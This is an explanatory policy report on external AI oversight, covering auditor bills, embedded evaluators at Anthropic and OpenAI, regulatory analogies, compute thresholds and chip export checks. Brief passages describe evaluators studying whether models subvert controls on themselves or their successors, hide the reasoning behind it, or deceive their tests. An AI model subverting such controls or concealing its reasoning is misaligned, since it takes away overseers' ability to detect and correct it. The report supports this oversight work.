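Some state legislators have turned to private auditors instead. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, although an earlier draft did.

An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, since a developer may release several models between audits. How useful an audit is will depend largely on whether auditors can judge a company's safety plan or only check that the company follows it. If they can only check compliance, a company with an undemanding plan would easily pass, and the White House Accord has the same weakness.

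Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in spring 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. The private bodies would examine how developers manage risk and report each year to the legislature and the attorney general. Because developers could choose their certifier, the bodies might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could revoke a body's designation, but would need enough technical staff to notice the leniency.

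The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would create a public register of AI auditors, run by a state agency that would also accept complaints of misconduct. The bill would restrict auditors from taking jobs at companies they had just audited. The audited company would receive the audit report. The bill would not require any company to commission an audit. Registration is also a weaker check than accreditation, because an auditor can register without passing a test of competence.

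| Bill | What auditors examine | Who approves them | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (2025 version) | How a developer that volunteers manages risk | Attorney general | The developer; regular reports to the state |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Whatever the audit in question covers | Nobody tests competence; a state agency keeps a register | The audited company |

Financial auditing has similar problems, but financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards, and AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. Accrediting AI auditors before people agree on what a competent audit involves could give weak audits official credibility.

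### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

This would be a large change from earlier practice. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave three outside investigators at first two days and eventually six at its offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, and one of them later complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its judgement of the company calls for some caution, but the complaint about the agents came from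 the investigator.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but a critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

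The agreement with METR is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

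These terms came after a dispute. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because details that show whether a model is dangerous can also help a rival copy it. Letting METR contest redactions in public is a good compromise, because readers learn that evidence is missing and whether METR thinks it matters, even though they can't see the evidence itself.

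Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, though those in the middle tier get less access than those in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Its placement there is awkward because biological weapons are among the dangers that most need independent scrutiny.

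METR had already criticised Anthropic before gaining this access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to provide much evidence about the overall risk. In November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build still more powerful AI. Working inside the company has so far not kept METR from publishing uncomfortable findings, but two months is a short time and capture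 usually develops slowly.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November. Their terms differ a lot.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask for Apollo's two public reports to leave out confidential material, but not to omit a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

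The rules on interviews are tighter. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Under these rules, an employee who wanted to report something their managers had hidden would have good reason to keep quiet.

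Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and covers computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so the public will not learn directly what it finds about them. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a dispute to that committee if executives do not settle it.

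METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. ITPro notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for those researchers, which makes the company look more like a useful contractor than an inspector.

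Evaluators have less access than employees under all of these arrangements, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. For example, they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Thezvi credits the company with voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

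By 4 December, Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be unable to answer its four questions, but it can at least say so publicly, which an ordinary contractor often couldn't.

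OpenAI's staff may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. Weeks before it announced the pilots, the company fired three employees, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with such evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in either case the firings give other employees reason to be cautious about answering evaluators' questions.

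OpenAI can replace an evaluator it dislikes by letting a short pilot end and choosing someone else. Anthropic's agreement gives METR more freedom, but no law requires the company to keep METR as an evaluator. Older industries have tried several ways to make inspectors harder to remove.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Plant owners must give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission chooses the inspectors and limits how long they stay at one plant so they do not grow too close to the people they supervise.

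Even so, inspectors missed a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that resident inspectors had seen warning signs, such as acid deposits and clogged air filters. They didn't understand what the signs could mean, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

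Embedded evaluators face the same danger, since six people cannot be experts in everything they see. They need specialists outside the company to consult, and redaction rules that allow it. The legal guarantee of access would also carry over well. But models are less stable than reactors, which run for decades to a known design. A developer may change a model several times in the months an inspector needs to learn how it works.

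### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

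The history of bank supervision suggests that a larger team would help less than Krell hopes. One federal regulator had around 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the trades out of its regular reports, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on the gap. Evaluators at an AI company may likewise not notice what is missing from the records that managers choose to give them, so they need to be able to search the company's systems themselves.

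Bank supervision also provides some of the best evidence of capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Supervisors needed the banks' cooperation to get information, and disagreement made their daily work harder. An evaluator embedded in an AI company has the same incentive to defer, and may also hope for a job there.

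Unlike METR, bank examiners have legal powers. They can demand records, and their agencies can punish a bank, but they keep most of their findings confidential. METR can publish its findings, which puts some pressure on companies that care about their reputations and much less on those that do not.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to certify work on its behalf. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but those employees still answer to the company that pays them.

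Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf had not passed on what they knew. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

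Boeing had also made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. An AI developer can likewise alter a model after testers have seen it. A regulator that relies on company tests should at least examine new and dangerous features itself, and require another review when they change.

Congress responded in late 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf. OpenAI, by contrast, approves Transluce's evaluators itself. Screening evaluators for security risks is sensible, but a neutral body could do it.

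Aviation offers little guidance on what AI testers should measure. Aircraft engineers have established safety standards and a long record of accidents, so a delegated employee often has a clear rule to apply. An AI developer's employee would have to decide what counts as a dangerous ability as well as whether the model has it. That makes delegation riskier in AI than it was at Boeing.

### Industry fees for drug review

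Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire reviewers and in return aims to meet review deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees sped up approvals, which matters for AI because one of the main objections to compulsory testing is that governments have too few testers.

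It is less clear whether the fees also reduced safety. The same office found that the FDA had withdrawn a higher share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, but that the size of the difference depended on which years were compared. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the effect is real, the deadline is a more likely cause than the fee, because a company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug.

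AI testers would have much shorter deadlines than drug reviewers. A drug stays off the market if its review runs late, but the American AI Security Act would let a developer go ahead if testing ran late, which would give companies some reason to answer testers' questions slowly.

The FDA also collects fees from many companies, so it depends little on any one of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an agency funded by their fees would lose a significant part of its budget if one stopped paying. Congress could reduce that dependence by setting a levy several years in advance, directing the money to a common fund, and barring developers from choosing their tester or withholding payment after a bad result.

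## What does computing power tell a government about a model?

Before a government can test a model, it has to know that somebody is building it. Developers can estimate how much computing power training will take before they start, so several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU set its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York chose 10^26, ten times as much.

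### Why compute became a handle for oversight

Advanced chips are easier to follow than researchers, who can work almost anywhere, or training datasets, which fit on a rack of disks. The chips are expensive, countable and made by very few firms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

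Counting chips is useful only if compute is related to a model's ability. For most of the past decade the two rose together, because developers with more compute could train larger models on more data, and those models usually performed better. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. His argument depends on this trend continuing, and he accepts that the argument would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

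Compute also gives governments early warning of a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission, so officials can learn about a model months before it can be tested.

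### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

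Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold but below the American states'. To reach the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula shows why a model's size alone is a poor guide to compute. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and another, more than six times as large, that took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model's developer used about eleven times as much data.

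Officials can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and by the speed each chip actually delivers. If 100,000 chips each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They would cross the EU's threshold in less than three days.

The length of the run depends heavily on the speed the chips actually deliver. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. The example assumes that the chips achieve 40% of that and lose the rest to delays such as waiting for data. At 30%, the same run would take 39 days. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. An error of that size would still leave a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP well above the 10^25 threshold, but it could hide a model just over it. A developer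 that estimated 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.1 × 10^25.

### Where the lines are

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more than that normally counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its provider then has basic duties such as documentation.

Developers can challenge the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can argue that a model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. They have to supply the evidence, and under the guidelines they can't argue that good safeguards make the model exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds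 of input and output the model handles.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without becoming its provider, although using the same amount to train a new model would trigger the EU's strictest duties.

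American lawmakers took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more computing power than that until President Trump revoked it in 2025. No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold or at any other round number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two would ban the 400-billion-parameter model, and the other two would only license or monitor it.

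*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure. Most risks rise gradually, so any threshold will treat some similar models differently. That is tolerable for a speed limit, which rarely needs to change, but harder to defend for a compute threshold, because the relationship between compute and a model's abilities keeps changing.

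### Why a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln g years. If efficiency triples each year, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds a rougher one from direct comparisons between models. The table converts these estimates to yearly gains, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. The last row gives the spread between individual comparisons instead of an uncertainty range.

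| What researchers measured | Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 2.3 years (1.2–4.0) |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 2.5 years (1.1–6.9) |
| Price of running open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 2.0 years (1.2–5.3) |
| Direct comparisons of models with matching abilities | Median about 10× (2–400×) | About 1 year (0.4–3.3) |

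The central estimates in the first three rows are close to threefold, but the ranges are so wide that a threshold might be badly out of date after a year or still reasonable after five. The price estimate is for running a model rather than training it, so it is only indirect evidence about training thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* itself calls the direct comparisons quite unreliable, because there are few suitable pairs of models.

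A yearly average may also be a misleading way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformer, the design used in today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If future progress is as uneven, a threshold could work well for years and then become obsolete within months.

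These gains are also much larger for big training runs. In a test at about 10^15 FLOP, the same researchers found a total gain of around eightfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field over a decade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that changes that help equally at every scale produced only about a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. So a developer with little compute doesn't get the full benefit of efficiency progress. This should reassure a regulator only modestly, though, because a developer working just below 10^25 FLOP uses nearly ten billion times as much compute as that test.

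Developers are using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in roughly 17 months. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that a model at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros to train, and noted that only a handful of companies made such models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

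A government can't use the same compute threshold for long both to watch the few most advanced models and to catch any model with a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. To watch only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as developers train them with more compute. But catching a particular ability means lowering the threshold, because training becomes more efficient and the ability takes less compute to train every year.

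The EU has mostly chosen to let its threshold move with the frontier. Its law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is much quicker than a new law. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nine months later the Commission had still not committed to one. Raising the threshold would be consistent with the Act, but it would release some models from the strictest duties even though they were no less dangerous than before.

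### What the count misses

The formula above covers pre-training, which until recently took nearly all of a model's training compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made it worthwhile for developers to use much more compute for post-training. Epoch AI thinks developers could use these methods to match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

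In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training is based on limited data and depends on the test used. But it considers the saving the main reason GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many useful tasks. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

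A regulator that ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute would have wrongly judged GPT-4.5 the more capable model. This doesn't prove that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because it lacked the time, experimental compute and data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute again once those limits eased.

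The American threshold may be too high to cover most state-of-the-art models. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most such models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, those models took less than 6 × 10^25. All of them could have been above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 that California later adopted.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total in the EU, even though the simple formula leaves it out. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers include nearly all compute that directly improves a model, even compute used to produce private training data that they later discard. They can leave out exploratory experiments, which is a big exclusion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The exclusion is fairly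 sensible, because a failed experiment teaches the staff something but adds nothing to the model. But a modest final training run may work only because of research that used a great deal of compute, and the legal total omits that research.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none attached a duty to the compute used when a model runs. He suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but UK AISI's cyber tests show that the effect is real: the strongest models completed much longer tasks when allowed 50 million tokens.

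Counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold would not easily fix this. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so 50 million tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example perform that many operations in one second. This is about a millionth of the model's training compute and would fall within the margin of error.

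Distillation creates another gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's developer has to count the roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP used to write the text, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. But if the larger model's training also counted, a modest chatbot trained on only a few thousand of its answers would face the same duties as the frontier model itself.

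### Thresholds as a first filter

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some want to combine them with measures closer to the risk, and others would avoid them. Sara Hooker, one of the best-known critics of the thresholds, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent, according to Ansari.

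Defenders of compute thresholds mostly make a smaller claim than the one Hooker attacks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, present a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as its mistakes do little harm and something else catches the models it misses. A threshold also has a practical advantage over judgements about danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. A very large training run therefore deserves some attention even if nobody can name the danger in advance.

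The burden of wrongly including a harmless model depends on what the government requires for models above the computing threshold. If the developer only has to send a short notice, the burden is small. Testing every model above the threshold would take far more work. Testing 30 models for 20 working days each would occupy nearly three full teams for a year, and governments are already short of testers.

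Mistakes below the compute threshold are more worrying, because a dangerous model there may get no government attention. The EU can designate smaller models, which helps, but officials have to learn about a model first. The threshold also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. This is one reason for governments to monitor chips and data centres directly.

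### Other ways to choose which models to examine

The alternatives avoid some of these problems, but each has a serious weakness of its own.

| Trigger | When officials can know it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Objective and cheap to estimate | Misses efficient, distilled and heavily used models |
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Before training, if the method is known | Ages more slowly | Nobody agrees on the adjustment |
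| Ability tests | During or after training | Closest to the actual danger | Someone has to test a model before knowing whether the rule covers it |
| Developer's spending | Before training | Covers experiments and internal models | Misses small, efficient companies |
| Number of users | After release | Shows how many people a fault could affect | Says little about misuse by a few people |

Regulators could adjust compute for efficiency, counting "effective compute" instead of the raw figure, but the result would depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. After three years, a regulator would multiply the raw figure by 8 if efficiency doubled each year, or by 216 if it rose sixfold each year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then count as either 8 × 10^25 or about 2 × 10^27, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure. Disclosing the methods that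 made a training run efficient would also reveal some of a company's most valuable secrets.

The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 depends on ability tests. These tests come late in a model's development, and a weak one can leave a dangerous model outside the rules. A developer that controls the test also has some reason not to try too hard. It may be able to stay below an ability threshold just by using a poor prompt, whereas to stay below a compute threshold it has to give up some training or hide it.

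A spending threshold applies to a company rather than a model, so it could cover research and internal use that a count of the final training run leaves out. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as OpenAI trained a flagship model with less compute. But companies can move costs between subsidiaries or years through accounting choices, and a company that rents chips cheaply or copies a rival's methods may build a dangerous model on a small budget. A spending threshold would also put duties on a rich company whose models were unremarkable.

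The number of users is a good measure of some risks, such as bad medical advice or large-scale manipulation. Annex XIII lists it as one reason to designate a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers are a poor trigger for oversight of weapons and hacking risks, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Governments also can't use them to spot risks before release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model whose weights are public.

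A combination of triggers would probably work better than any single one. A fairly low compute threshold could require a developer to notify the government before training, and ability tests could then determine which models face expensive duties. A spending threshold could cover the largest companies' internal work. The EU comes close to this, but it attaches its full set of systemic-risk duties to the compute figure unless the developer wins an exemption, which makes the choice of figure more important. If passing 10^25 FLOP meant only a notice and a short test, the Commission could keep the current threshold, and it would matter much less that dozens of models were crossing it.

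## How can a government check chips, data centres and cloud customers?

Outsiders can rarely verify a developer's estimate of its training compute, but a government could check the chips' export papers, electricity use and rental contracts. It could make such checks at seven points between the chip factory and the finished model. The table shows the position in early December 2026. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

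| Check | Who holds the information | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers | BIS | In force; covers more countries since 19 November 2026 |
| Register of large purchases | Sellers and buyers | Nobody in full; BIS can see export filings | Proposed |
| Location check | The chip's operator and Nvidia | Nvidia, and the US government during audits | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign customers; a US bill awaits final votes |
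| Report of a large data centre | The operator | The Commerce Department, under the old US rule | US duty withdrawn in January 2025; Malaysia plans its own |
| Identity check on cloud customers | The cloud provider | The chip exporter, which keeps records for BIS | In force for many foreign data centres that use US chips; a broader 2024 US proposal was never in force |
| Notice of a large training run | The developer | The European Commission; formerly the US government too | In force in the EU; US federal duty withdrawn in January 2025 |
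| Inspection on site | The operator | BIS or the exporter | In use for exported chips |

The American rules now in force apply mainly to exports, so a developer that buys its chips in the United States and trains a model in its own data centre there faces almost none of these checks.

### Export licences and purchase records

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. An exporter that applies for a licence tells BIS who will receive the chips and how many. It also files the details of each shipment electronically before the goods leave.

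In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The interim rule that did so also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them.

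Chips often change hands after the licensed sale. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for a later resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs and cannot deliberately avoid seeing them. Foreign resellers are liable too, but BIS may need another government's help to get their records. BIS also has a small budget and old technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 budget year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap.

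A register of large purchases would show who owns the chips now. Some proposals for international agreements include one, but the United States has only parts of one. Export filings total a company's shipments but do not show whether the chips are still where they were sent. Foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance are the exception, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending that duty to other large foreign buyers would probably be the easiest way to start a register, though it would miss chips that never leave the United States.

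### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The following month BIS began judging each licence application for such sales separately instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening. Eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff.

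The American licensing records released in November 2026 show approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, but they are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies run. American approval does not guarantee delivery, because Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

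Sales could become even harder. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. None had become law by 4 December.

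### What is known about diversion

The most detailed public account of chip smuggling comes from a 2026 American indictment, which charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. As of their account, no court had ruled on the charges.

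Trade figures are harder to interpret. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally. But Chinese companies could also rent chips in those countries, which seemed lawful at the time, and the import figures look the same either way.

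The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The United States bars Blackwell exports to China, and officials had already claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using them. If the study is right, it shows what kind of chip trained the models, but not whether the chips were in Shenzhen or in a rented data centre in Malaysia.

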